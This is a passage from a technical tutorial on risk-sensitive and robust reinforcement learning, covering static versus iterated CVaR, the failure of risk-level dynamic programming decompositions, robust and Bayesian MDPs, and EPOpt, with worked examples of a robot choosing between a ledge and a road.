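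Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the total return of the episode, which matches what people usually mean by "the worst 5% of episodes". The two versions can give different values because CVaR lacks the tower property, which makes an average of averages equal the overall average and a minimum of minimums equal the overall minimum.

Iterated CVaR can be far more conservative than static CVaR, because its reweighting compounds across steps. Take an episode of five steps, with four transitions between them, and α = 0.1. Each backup can multiply the probability of a bad next state by 10, so a path with four bad transitions can get 10⁴ = 10,000 times its real weight. Static CVaR never multiplies the probability of a path by more than 10. Suppose each transition has a 0.1 chance of a slip, with a reward of −1 for a slip and 0 otherwise. The average total reward is then −0.4, and the static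 CVaR is about −1.56. The iterated CVaR is −4, the total from slipping every time, which has a probability of one in 10,000.

In this example iterated CVaR equals the worst case, as it does whenever the bad transition at each step has probability at least α. A robot whose wheels slip with probability 0.1 would therefore be as paralysed under iterated CVaR at α = 0.1 as it was under the minimum.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) describes the contrast using an adversary who multiplies the transition probabilities by chosen factors. (The paper minimises costs; everything here is converted to rewards.) Under iterated CVaR, the limit on these multipliers resets at every step. Under static CVaR, the product of the multipliers along any path through the episode cannot exceed 1/α. If that limit is 10 and the adversary uses a multiplier of 5 on the first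 transition, the product of the multipliers on the rest of the path can be at most 2.

Iterated CVaR can also give different scores to policies with identical distributions of returns. Suppose one policy loses 100 with probability 0.01, decided in a single transition. Another loses 100 only if two transitions in a row go wrong, each with probability 0.1. Both lose 100 in 1% of episodes, but at α = 0.1 the iterated CVaR is −10 for the first policy and −100 for the second. Petrik lists this as a drawback of the measure, along with its being hard to interpret and a poor approximation of static risk. On five test problems in his tutorial, policies that optimised iterated CVaR scored below policies optimised without regard to risk. The scores measured static risk, so the results suggest that iterated CVaR is a bad substitute for static CVaR, but they don't count against using it when the designer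 wants caution at every step.

### Why the best static policy remembers

Static CVaR has a difficulty in common with Coraluppi and Marcus's floor, which is that the right action can depend on what has already happened. Suppose that before reaching the fork the robot crosses a yard, where with probability 0.04 it damages its cargo and loses 200. It then chooses the ledge or the road as before, and the designer maximises the static CVaR of the whole trip at α = 0.05, without discounting:

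| Route after damage | Route after no damage | CVaR of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Road | −154.6 |
| Ledge | Ledge | −172.0 |
| Road | Ledge | −174.5 |
| Ledge | Road | −152.1 |

The best policy takes the ledge after damage and the road otherwise. Every trip with damage is among the worst 5% whichever route the robot takes, so only the average over those trips matters, and the ledge has the better average. Trips without damage fill the last 1% of the tail, so in those the robot should guard against its worst outcomes. The floor had the opposite effect, since a robot that had already lost a lot had to take the safer road.

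The policy is also time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent would abandon its plan if it replanned partway through. After damaging its cargo, a robot that recalculated the 5% CVaR from the fork onwards would get −12 for the ledge and 4 for the road, and would take the road. Both calculations are correct, but the original one covers the worst 5% of all trips, while the new one covers the worst 5% of trips that continue from this point.

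Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, give a small example of another oddity. (They use costs instead of rewards and a level τ = 1 − α, and they call CVaR "average value at risk".) In the example, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.4. The agent's first move has an even chance of leading to a state where the next reward is −1. Otherwise, the agent can choose a second move with a reward of 0 or one with a reward of −0.5. Both plans have a static CVaR of −0.4, because the episodes that reach the bad state make up the whole tail and the agent's choice in the other episodes doesn't affect it. An agent that optimises only CVaR may therefore give up reward in episodes that are going well. Giving the average return a small weight in the objective would break such ties.

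### Carrying the running return in the state

Bäuerle and Ott also solve the problem of history exactly. They start from the formula with the target z, and optimise over policies as well as targets:

max over π of CVaR_α(G) = max over z of [ z − (1/α) min over π of E max(z − G, 0) ]

Maximising over policies and then targets gives the same result as maximising over targets and then policies, so they can fix the target first. The inner problem is then to minimise an average, the expected shortfall below a known target. It fits an ordinary MDP if the state also includes how much of the target remains. After receiving a reward r, the agent updates this number:

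z′ = (z − r) / γ

Dividing by γ converts the remainder into the units of the next step, where rewards count for less. The final penalty is the part of the target the agent has not reached. The best policy depends only on the current state and the remaining target.

For the robot with the yard, the best target is 4. If it damages its cargo, the remaining target is 204, which it can't reach by either route. It then takes the ledge because the expected shortfall there is 204 − 8.9 = 195.1, compared with 198.2 on the road. If the cargo is intact, the target is still 4. The robot always reaches it by road, while the ledge has an expected shortfall of 0.01 × 104 = 1.04, so it takes the road. The total is 4 − 20 × 0.04 × 195.1 = −152.1, which matches the table.

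This also helps explain the time inconsistency. Bäuerle and Ott point out that an agent can keep to its plan if it carries forward the updated target instead of α. A robot that has lost 200 and still minimises its shortfall from 4 has no reason to change its plan at the fork.

Adding a summary of the past to the state dates back at least to 1977, according to the survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021). *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) still handles static risk this way, by tracking the accumulated cost. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) does something similar for VaR, with a final penalty that depends only on whether the agent misses the target, not by how much.

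The drawback, as with the floor, is the number of extra states. If each of 20 steps can add one of two amounts, and no two sequences add up to the same total, there are more than a million possible totals. With continuous rewards there are infinitely many, so the designer has to choose a range and a grid that suit the task. The method is exact in principle, but storing the remaining target on a grid makes it approximate. The search over targets can also have several peaks, because each target may call for a different policy.

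### Planning over risk levels

Chow and colleagues proposed to track a different number, the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. They built on a theorem by Pflug and Pichler that splits the CVaR of a policy among the possible next states:

CVaR_α(G) = min over ξ of Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(G | s′)

The multipliers ξ(s′) have the same limits as in the dual form and determine how much of the tail comes from each next state. The fraction of a state's own episodes that belong to the tail is αξ(s′). For the robot with damaged cargo, every episode is in the tail, so the multiplier is 20 and the risk level rises from 0.05 to 1. The robot should then maximise its average return. For the robot with intact cargo, which has probability 0.96, episodes with a total probability of only 0.01 are in the tail. The risk level therefore drops to about 0.0104, and the robot should be extremely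 careful. The weighted sum is 0.8 × (−191.1) + 0.2 × 4 = −152.1, as before.

The theorem concerns a fixed policy. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues gave each state a value for every risk level y, and let the agent choose its action in the backup:

V(s, y) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over ξ of Σ p(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) ]

They proved that repeated backups converge. They also stated as theorems that the value reached is the best achievable static CVaR and that acting greedily on it is optimal. Since the risk level y is continuous, their program stores V at a finite set of levels and interpolates between them, and they bounded the resulting error. They tested the program on path planning in a grid of thousands of states.

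The method looked like a great improvement. Every task has the same range of risk levels, so the grid doesn't need to be tuned to the scale of the rewards, and a single run seemed to give the best policy for every α. Other researchers adopted it, including for motion planning in automated vehicles.

### The swap that fails

The convergence result is correct, but the two optimality theorems are wrong. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can overestimate the best CVaR and return a suboptimal policy, no matter how fine the grid is.

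Their counterexample has a single decision and α = 0.5. The agent starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In s₂ it always gets 10. In s₁ it can choose action a₁, which returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, or action a₂, which always returns 0.

There are only two deterministic policies, and randomising between them doesn't improve on the better one. If the agent chooses a₁, the worst half of all episodes consists of the 20% that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. If it chooses a₂, the worst half consists of all the episodes that start in s₁, and the CVaR is 0. The best achievable CVaR is 0.

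The risk-level program goes through the possible shares of the tail that come from s₁. With these probabilities, the share is also the risk level in s₁. Each entry below is the weighted sum from the decomposition:

| Share of the tail from s₁ | Sum with a₁ | Sum with a₂ | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

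The correct calculation finds the lowest sum for each action, −14 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, and then picks the higher one, 0. The program instead picks the better action in each row and then finds the lowest result, which is 4, a CVaR that no policy has.

In symbols, the program replaces a maximum of minima with a minimum of maxima:

max over π of min over ξ ≤ min over ξ of max over π

The left side is the true problem, in which the agent commits to a policy and the tail then consists of the worst episodes under that policy. On the right side, the agent learns what share of the tail s₁ accounts for before it chooses an action, and can tailor the action to that share. This extra information can only help, so the program's value is never below the true value. Chow and colleagues assumed that the two sides were equal. Bäuerle and Ott could safely exchange their two operations because both were maximisations.

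In this example the program can still return the right action, since a₁ and a₂ tie at the share it selects. A larger example by Hau and colleagues removes that escape. Again α is 0.5 and the two starting states are equally likely, but s₂ now returns 200 and s₁ offers three actions. Action a₁ returns −600 with probability 0.25 and 600 otherwise, a₂ returns 0, and a₃ returns −100 or 400 with equal probability. The true static CVaRs, including one higher and one lower risk level, are:

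| Action in s₁ | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −200 | 0 | 133 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| a₃ | −100 | 50 | 100 |

At α = 0.5 the best action is a₃, with a CVaR of 50. The program calculates a value of 100 and selects a₁ or a₂, whose true CVaR is 0. It never selects a₃ at any risk level, because in s₁ one of the other two actions always has a higher CVaR. Action a₃ is a compromise, best only for an agent that must commit before the tail is known. Hau and colleagues show that increasing the size of the rewards can make the loss arbitrarily large, and that the loss can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

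These constructed examples don't show how often the method goes wrong on practical problems. But when it does, the user gets no warning, and the error is always too optimistic, which is worse than too pessimistic for a method meant to provide safety.

### The cause of the error

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to the way the program evaluates policies that depend on the risk level. In the example with three actions, the program's policy in s₁ takes a₁ if the risk level is above 0.5 and a₂ otherwise. The program starts from α = 0.5 and leaves the risk level at 0.5 on arrival in s₁, so the agent takes a₂ and gets 0. The program's value of 100 is the average of this 0 and the 200 from s₂.

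The worst half of the episodes are actually those that start in s₁, and they all return 0. To detect this, the program would have to assign the entire tail to s₁, which raises the risk level there to 1. But at that risk level the policy switches to a₁, whose average return is 300. The program can't evaluate the combination that occurs, a₂ with the whole tail in s₁, because assigning the whole tail to s₁ changes the action.

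Godbout and Durand turn this into a general condition. The program's value for a policy is correct exactly when a suitable risk level can be assigned to every point of every episode. The levels must reproduce the true tail, respect the limits on the multipliers at each step, and lead the policy to the actions it really takes. If no such assignment exists, the value is too high. Policies that ignore the risk level always meet the condition, because changing the level can't change their actions. Some policies that use the risk level also meet it. In the same example, the policy that takes a₃ at risk levels of 0.5 and above and a₂ below 0.5 has a calculated value of 50, which is also its true CVaR.

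Godbout and Durand also proved that, in general, no single policy that sees only the state and the risk level can be optimal for every α. In the table above, the best action is a₂ at α = 0.25, a₃ at α = 0.5 and a₁ at α = 0.75, but the risk level on arrival in s₁ under the best policy is 0.5 in all three cases. A single policy would therefore have to take three different actions in the same situation. A better way of computing the values would not remove the problem, because the result doesn't depend on the algorithm. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. They leave open how common the evaluation errors are, and whether a program could detect them without calculating the true tail.

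### What survives

Pflug and Pichler's theorem still holds for evaluating a fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues give a new proof of it. A fixed policy here is one whose actions do not depend on the hypothetical multipliers. Godbout and Durand's example shows that evaluation can give the wrong value for a policy that chooses its actions based on the current risk level, even when nobody is trying to improve the policy.

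The program's output is also useful as an upper bound. Its exact value is at least as high as the best achievable CVaR, which is at least as high as the true CVaR of the policy it returns. A designer can estimate that true CVaR by running the policy many times in the model and averaging the worst α fraction of the returns. If the estimate is close to the program's value, the policy is close to optimal for that model. In the example with three actions, the estimate would be 0 and the program's value 100, which would reveal the problem. However, a gap doesn't show which of the two numbers is far from the optimum.

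Hau and colleagues stress that Bäuerle and Ott's method is unaffected, because it avoids the invalid exchange of a maximum and a minimum. Hau and colleagues also showed that a similar published decomposition for entropic value at risk, a more cautious relative of CVaR, gives wrong values even for a fixed policy.

For VaR, planning over risk levels does work. The reason is that VaR can be split using a maximum:

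VaR_α(G) = max over β of min over s′ of VaR_{β(s′)}(G | s′), where Σ p(s′) β(s′) ≤ α

Here β(s′) is the probability of missing the target that the planner permits after reaching s′. The planner divides a total allowance of α among the next states to make the weakest guarantee as high as possible. Choosing the allowances and choosing the policy are both maximisations, so their order doesn't matter. Once the allowances are set, the agent can choose its best action separately in each next state. Hau and colleagues prove that the resulting program finds the best VaR over any finite number of steps. They also correct details of an earlier method by Li, Zhong and Brandeau.

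But this correct program finds a policy that few designers would want for the robot with the yard. The policy lets the 4% of trips with damaged cargo miss the target, which uses 0.04 of the allowance of 0.05. The remaining 0.01 just covers the falls on the other trips, which have a total probability of 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0096. The robot therefore takes the ledge when its cargo is intact, for a VaR of 10. After damage, the two routes score the same in the program, because the size of a loss below the target does not affect VaR.

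## When the model itself is uncertain

So far the robot has known that a trip along the ledge ends in a fall 1% of the time. In practice it would have to estimate this probability, and several estimates may fit the data about equally well. Suppose the robot has an ensemble of five models, treats them as equally likely to be right, and gets these predictions:

| Model | Chance of a fall | Expected value of the ledge |
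|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0.01 | 8.9 |
| C | 0.01 | 8.9 |
| D | 0.02 | 7.8 |
| E | 0.10 | −1 |

All five models give the road an expected value of 5.8. The values in the last column already average over luck, so the differences between them reflect only the robot's uncertainty about which model is right.

The mean of the column is 6.92, so a robot that maximises the mean takes the ledge. The minimum is −1, so a robot that plans for the worst model takes the road. At α = 0.4 the VaR is 8.9, which favours the ledge. (Some definitions of a quantile give 7.8 here, but the choice is the same.) The 40% CVaR, the average of the two lowest values, is 3.4, which favours the road. VaR and CVaR disagree because VaR ignores how bad model E is. A robot that maximises CVaR takes the ledge only if α is above about 0.71.

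To be cautious about luck instead, we can take the 40% CVaR of the outcome of a single trip. The chance of a fall, averaged over the five models, is 0.028, so this CVaR is 10 − 3.08/0.4 = 2.3. If many more trips established that the chance of a fall is exactly 0.028, the CVaR over outcomes would stay at 2.3, but the CVaR over models would rise from 3.4 to 6.92 because no uncertainty about the model would remain.

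### A worst case over models

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy for an MDP can be very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. Their remedy, which Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, developed independently, is the robust MDP. It replaces each transition distribution p(s′ | s, a) with an uncertainty set 𝒫(s, a) of distributions that the designer considers plausible. The agent then maximises its lowest average return under any model in the set:

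max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[G | π, P]

Iyengar interprets this as a game. The agent commits to a policy, and an imaginary adversary, who has seen the policy, picks the model under which it does worst. The corresponding robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

The sum still averages over next states, and the minimum applies only to the choice of distribution. Three backups from earlier sections are special cases. If each set contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. If it contains every distribution over the support, the minimising distribution puts all the probability on the worst next state, which gives the worst-case backup. If it contains every reweighting of one distribution with multipliers up to 1/α, the result is iterated CVaR.

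A common choice is to include every distribution within some distance of an estimate. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If this distance can be at most ψ, the adversary's best move is to shift ψ/2 of probability from the best next states to the worst one. If the estimated chance of a fall is 0.01 and ψ is 0.06, the adversary can raise that chance to 0.04. The ledge is then worth 10 − 110 × 0.04 = 5.6, and the robot takes the road.

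The choice of distance also determines whether the adversary can introduce outcomes to which the estimate gives zero probability. A limit on the usual form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of how far apart two distributions are, excludes such outcomes. Limits on L1 distance and on transport cost, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, allow them. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, list this among the advantages of transport cost.

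Robust planning need not take much more computing time than ordinary planning. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) gives an algorithm for uncertainty sets bounded by Kullback–Leibler divergence that has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion. Both this result and the robust Bellman equation depend on an assumption about what the adversary is allowed to do.

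### Why the adversary chooses state by state

The assumption, called rectangularity, is that the adversary chooses a distribution independently for each state and action. Iyengar proved that the main results for ordinary MDPs still hold with rectangular sets. Repeated backups converge, and some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. These results hold because each backup can find its own minimum without checking that it is compatible with the minima for other states and actions. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) note in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary sets of models, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

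The drawback is extra caution, because the adversary can combine errors that could not occur together. Suppose a trip crosses two ledges, and the wind blows from either the north or the south throughout, but the robot doesn't know which. A north wind gives the first ledge a fall probability of 0.1 and makes the second safe, and a south wind does the reverse. With the same rewards as before, and if the trip continues after a fall, the two crossings have an expected total reward of −1 + 10 = 9 under either wind. A rectangular adversary can apply the north wind at the first ledge and the south wind at the second, which lowers the total to −2. If another route gave a guaranteed reward of 6, the robot would take it, even though the ledges are better under either wind.

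Rectangular sets are also too cautious when the errors are unrelated. If a route had ten ledges, each with a fall probability independently and equally likely to be any of the five in the table, all ten would be at 0.10 in only about one in ten million cases. Yet the worst case in a rectangular set is always that one. If a single unknown number governs all ten ledges, the rectangular set adds no excess caution, because the worst value for one ledge is then the worst for all.

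A weaker form of rectangularity makes the adversary choose once per state instead of once per state and action. Suppose one action earns 10 under model A and 0 under model B, and a second action does the reverse. An adversary that chooses separately for each action can hold the agent to 0 however the agent acts. If the adversary must choose one model for the state, the agent can earn 5 on average under either model by tossing a fair coin to pick an action. The backups are still tractable, but the best policy may have to randomise.

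Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, seek a compromise between rectangular sets, which can be highly conservative, and general sets, which are intractable. In their model, a set of common factors determines the transition probabilities in different states, so the errors are linked. Rectangularity is still the usual assumption. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) says that it guarantees tractability but can also be conservative.

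In Iyengar's formulation, the adversary can choose different probabilities each time the agent visits the same state, although the true probabilities may never change. He calls this assumption particularly troublesome for tasks with no end, but shows that its effects are not serious if the agent must follow one fixed rule.

### From data to a guaranteed return

With enough data, a designer can choose an uncertainty set that probably contains the true model. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) take a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β, and find the policy with the highest worst-case average return over that region. With confidence of at least 1 − β, the policy's average return in the real environment is at least this calculated worst case.

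Standard confidence regions tend to be very large. A common one, which Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, use as a baseline, is an L1 set derived from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average. For an MDP with S states and A actions, and n recorded transitions from the state and action in question, its radius is

ψ = √[ (2/n) log(S A 2^S / δ) ]

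where δ is the permitted probability of error. Take five states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and 100 trips along the ledge, one of which ended in a fall. The radius is 0.42, so the adversary can raise the chance of a fall from 0.01 to about 0.22, and the ledge is worth −14. Even if the observed rate stayed at 0.01 and the robot already knew the value of the road, it would need about 5,500 trips before choosing the ledge. Because of the term 2^S, the trips required per action grow roughly in proportion to the number of states, and the whole dataset roughly with its square.

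Petrik and Russell reduced this caution in their experiments by assuming that transitions missing from the data are impossible. This makes the sets much smaller in environments where each action has few possible results. But if none of the 100 trips had ended in a fall, the assumption would also rule out falls.

### The percentile criterion

The guarantee that a designer wants concerns the return, and containing the true model is only a means to it. The percentile criterion, which Lobo and colleagues credit to work by Delage and Mannor in 2010, optimises the guarantee directly. It starts from a posterior distribution: the probability of each possible model, given the data and the designer's prior beliefs. It then looks for the policy with the highest return y such that the policy's average return is at least y with posterior probability 1 − α:

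max over π of VaR_α( E[G | π, P] ), where P follows the posterior

In the five-model example at α = 0.4, the ledge guarantees 8.9 with probability 0.6, because three of the five models give it at least that much. The road guarantees 5.8, so the criterion selects the ledge.

The calculation is easy with only two routes, but in general optimising the criterion is NP-hard. A policy may do badly under a fraction α of the models, and the optimiser has to choose which ones to ignore. With 1,000 models sampled from the posterior and α = 0.05, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose the 50. Each remaining model applies to the whole episode, so the transition probabilities in different states are linked and the problem isn't rectangular. Gradually improving a policy may not find the best one either, because the VaR can have several local maxima.

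Planners therefore optimise a lower bound on the VaR by building a rectangular set that contains the true model with probability 1 − α and solving the robust MDP over it. The bound is valid but can be very loose. In an example by Lobo and colleagues, an action leads to one of three final states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Their average posterior probabilities are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, so the expected reward is about 0.19. At α = 0.2, the L1 set needs a radius of 0.277, and its worst distribution has an expected reward of 0.025. The VaR is much higher, at 0.17 according to Lobo and colleagues and about 0.15 by an exact calculation.

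Most of the uncertainty in this example is about how the probability divides between the first two states. This uncertainty doesn't affect the reward, which is the same in both states, but the set has to be wide enough to cover it. The adversary then uses the whole width to make the third state more likely.

### Sets fitted to the decision

Petrik and Russell concluded that the set of models doesn't have to contain the true model. The guarantee only requires each robust backup to be no higher than the true backup for the value function that the planner ends up with. A confidence region ensures this for every policy and every value function at once, which is far more than necessary.

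They compared two Bayesian ways to build the sets. One draws 1,000 samples from the posterior for each state and action and takes the smallest L1 set around the mean that contains enough of them. This is a credible region, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence region. It can use prior knowledge, such as how a population grows, but it still tries to contain the true model. The other method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), fits the sets to the values in a loop:

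1. Start with a guess at the value function.
2. For each state and action, use posterior samples to find a low quantile of the expected value of the next state. Any distribution that gives this value or less is pessimistic enough.
3. Build the smallest L1 set that includes at least one such distribution, and solve the robust MDP with these sets.
4. If the sets are also pessimistic enough for the new value function, stop. Otherwise add it to a list, and rebuild the sets so that they work for every value function on the list.

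The loop may never end, in which case the planner can fall back on credible regions for the states and actions that still fail the test.

In a test with one action and five possible next states, Petrik and Russell asked for guarantees with 95% confidence. The guarantees from Hoeffding sets and credible regions never failed, so they were more cautious than necessary. Those from RSVF failed about 5% of the time, as intended. On two complete MDPs, RSVF gave guaranteed returns closer to the true optimum than the other methods, but none of the guarantees failed, so RSVF was still too cautious. Petrik and Russell expect that using sets other than rectangular L1 sets would help.

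Lobo and colleagues dispense with the explicit set. Their backup applies VaR to the posterior directly:

V(s) = max over a of VaR_α over p of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

The program samples models from the posterior, calculates the bracketed term under each, takes the α-quantile, and repeats this for every state until the values settle. In effect, it solves a robust MDP whose uncertainty set changes with the value function. Lobo and colleagues prove that, with enough data, any credible region must be larger than this set in some direction, by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of states. By their formula, at α = 0.05 the factor is at least 1.9 with five states and 5.0 with 50.

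To guarantee the values of all S states at once with probability 1 − δ, the backup must use α = δ/S. With 50 states and δ = 0.05, α is 0.001, so with fewer than 1,000 sampled models the quantile is the minimum and the method optimises the worst case over models. The method also ignores correlations between errors in different states, which Lobo and colleagues call its main limitation.

They tested it on a swimmer in a river (5 states), the control of a pest population (50 states, with a smaller and a larger set of posterior samples) and the management of an inventory (30 states). The scores below are the 5% quantile of each policy's average return over models held out from training, so higher is better:

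| Method | River | Inventory | Pests (fewer samples) | Pests (more samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR backup | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Credible region, weighted L1 | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Credible region, plain L1 | 67.3 | 369.7 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0.0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |
| Average over models | 61.8 | 460.6 | −3,647 | −6,933 |

The VaR backup clearly beats the credible regions on the pest domain, but on the river domain the difference is within the margin of error. Hoeffding sets do badly throughout. The average over models, which Lobo and colleagues call the soft-robust method, offers no guarantee, but it has the best score on inventory. It also beats the VaR backup on two of the domains when the score is the 30% quantile. Taking a quantile at every step apparently gives up too much return when the designer wants only mild caution. The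 held-out models come from the same posterior as the training models, so the scores don't measure performance when the posterior is wrong.

### A risk measure over models as an adversary

CVaR can replace VaR in this kind of backup, which can then be interpreted exactly as a robust problem. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) proves this for all coherent risk measures. A risk measure is coherent if better outcomes never get a worse score, adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the score, doubling every outcome doubles the score, and mixing two gambles never scores worse than the average of their separate scores. CVaR and the mean are coherent, but VaR breaks the last condition.

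They prove that applying a coherent risk measure over models at every step is equivalent to solving a distributionally robust problem, in which an adversary chooses a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. The adversary can only reweight the original distribution, as in the dual form of CVaR, and the risk measure sets the limits on the weights.

At α = 0.4 in the five-model example, the adversary can multiply each model's probability of 0.2 by up to 2.5, so it gives models D and E a probability of 0.5 each. The ledge's expected value is then 0.5 × 7.8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.4, which is the CVaR from before. Averaging the two models gives a fall probability of 0.06, and the ledge's expected value is also 3.4 under a single model with that probability. Optimising CVaR over a distribution of models is therefore the same as planning for the worst of a set of blended models.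 No blend can be worse than model E, so this does not protect the robot if the true chance of a fall is 0.3.

In practice, the program never has to search for the adversary's choice. It samples a few models, calculates the backup under each, sorts the results, and takes a weighted average that gives the lowest results the most weight. Queeney and Benosman used five samples and a measure called the Wang transform, which gives some weight to every sample. At their setting, the weights from the worst result to the best are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. With these weights, the average for the five models of the ledge is 4.1, so this robot would also take the road.

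In their experiments, the agent trains in one simulator, and the program creates variants of each recorded transition by changing the movement in each dimension by up to 20%. None of the models are learned. They are concerned with a lasting difference between the training environment and the environment where the agent is used, which more training data would not remove. They suggest studying the epistemic uncertainty of learned models in future work.

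They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, involving a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. An agent could violate a safety condition in at most 100 of 1,000 time steps on average. After training, they changed the physics of the simulator and recorded how often the policies still met this limit. Reward and safety cost are relative to standard safe reinforcement learning:

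| Method | Policies within the limit | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over perturbed models | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Risk-averse over perturbed models | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Training on varied simulators, relevant variation | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Training on varied simulators, other variation | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

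Averaging over several models accounts for 23 of the 29 percentage points gained in safety, and risk aversion adds the other 6. The risk-averse method earned no less reward than the standard method, presumably because a policy tuned to one simulator loses reward as well as safety when the physics changes. Training on varied simulators earned the most reward, but only when the designers varied the property that changed in the tests. The adversary was slightly safer than the risk-averse method, but it interferes with the agent's actions during training, which could be dangerous on a real robot.

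### Caution that fades as data accumulate

If the distribution over models is a posterior, it narrows as the agent collects data, and caution about the model should decrease. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how fast this happens for the backup

V(s) = max over a of CVaR_α over θ of [ r(s, a) + γ E_θ V(s′) ]

where θ stands for the unknown parameters of the model and follows the current posterior. (Their risk level runs in the opposite direction, so that values near 1 are the most cautious. The figures here are converted.) For a fixed policy and a large amount of data, they prove that the calculated value is on average lower than the true value, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions. A single backup lowers the value by about

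γ c_α σ / √n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value, n is the number of recorded transitions for that state and action, and c_α is 2.06 at α = 0.05, the same constant as in the CVaR of a Gaussian. The reductions add up over successive steps.

When the true chance of a fall is 0.01, the outcome of a trip along the ledge has a standard deviation of about 10.9. Without discounting, the reduction at α = 0.05 is about 0.71 after 1,000 trips and 0.36 after 4,000, so the calculated value of the ledge rises from about 8.2 to 8.5, close to the true value of 8.9. The formula is unreliable for small samples because 50 trips, for example, would usually include no falls.

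Hoeffding sets also shrink as 1/√n, so caution fades with more data as it does in Bayesian methods, but they start much wider. After 1,000 trips, the ledge's value under the Hoeffding set from the earlier example is still only 1.6. The two methods are not quite comparable, because the Hoeffding set's guarantee covers all states and actions at once, while the CVaR backup has no such guarantee.

Wang and Zhou turned the backup into a learning algorithm. Before each episode, it samples about 1/α models from the posterior and calculates a cautious policy, then follows that policy for a few steps and updates the posterior. At α = 1 it uses a single sample and becomes Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the agent acts as if one randomly drawn model were true. They tested it on Frozen Lake, a small grid world with slippery ice and four holes, and measured regret, the total value lost during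 learning compared with following the best policy throughout.

At α = 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the cautious agents had less regret than Thompson sampling. The best setting depended on how hard it was to climb out of a hole: α = 0.01 did best when an attempt succeeded 10% of the time, and α = 0.2 did best when it succeeded 80% of the time. Very cautious agents tended to do well early, when data were scarce, but could build up more regret later. The agent with α = 0.01 also needed 253 seconds of computing time, compared with 34 for α = 0.1 and 10 for Thompson sampling.

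The late regret is related to the theorem's assumption that data keep arriving for every state and action the policy uses. If the robot starts out too unsure of the ledge to try it, n for the ledge stays at zero, so the robot remains cautious about the ledge even as its estimate of the road improves.

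## Training a policy on the worst imagined rollouts

The backups described so far update every state in a table, which is impossible for a robot whose joints can take infinitely many positions. A designer can instead simulate a batch of rollouts and train the policy only on those with the lowest returns. This adds little code to an ordinary training algorithm, but it works only if the batch contains the bad outcomes the policy needs to avoid.

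### EPOpt step by step

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, applied the idea to simulated robots with uncertain physics. One of them, the hopper, has a single leg and earns reward for moving forward quickly. The designer doesn't know its exact torso mass, ground friction, joint damping or joint inertia, and describes each by a probability distribution. For the torso mass this is a Gaussian with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, limited to values between 3 and 9. Every draw of the four numbers gives a complete simulator. One iteration of EPOpt has five steps:

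1. Draw N sets of parameters, which give N simulators. In the experiments N is 240.
2. Run the current policy once in each simulator and record the return.
3. Find the ε-percentile of the N returns, where ε is the paper's symbol for the risk level α.
4. Discard every rollout with a return above that percentile. At ε = 0.1, 24 of the 240 remain.
5. Update the policy on the remaining rollouts.

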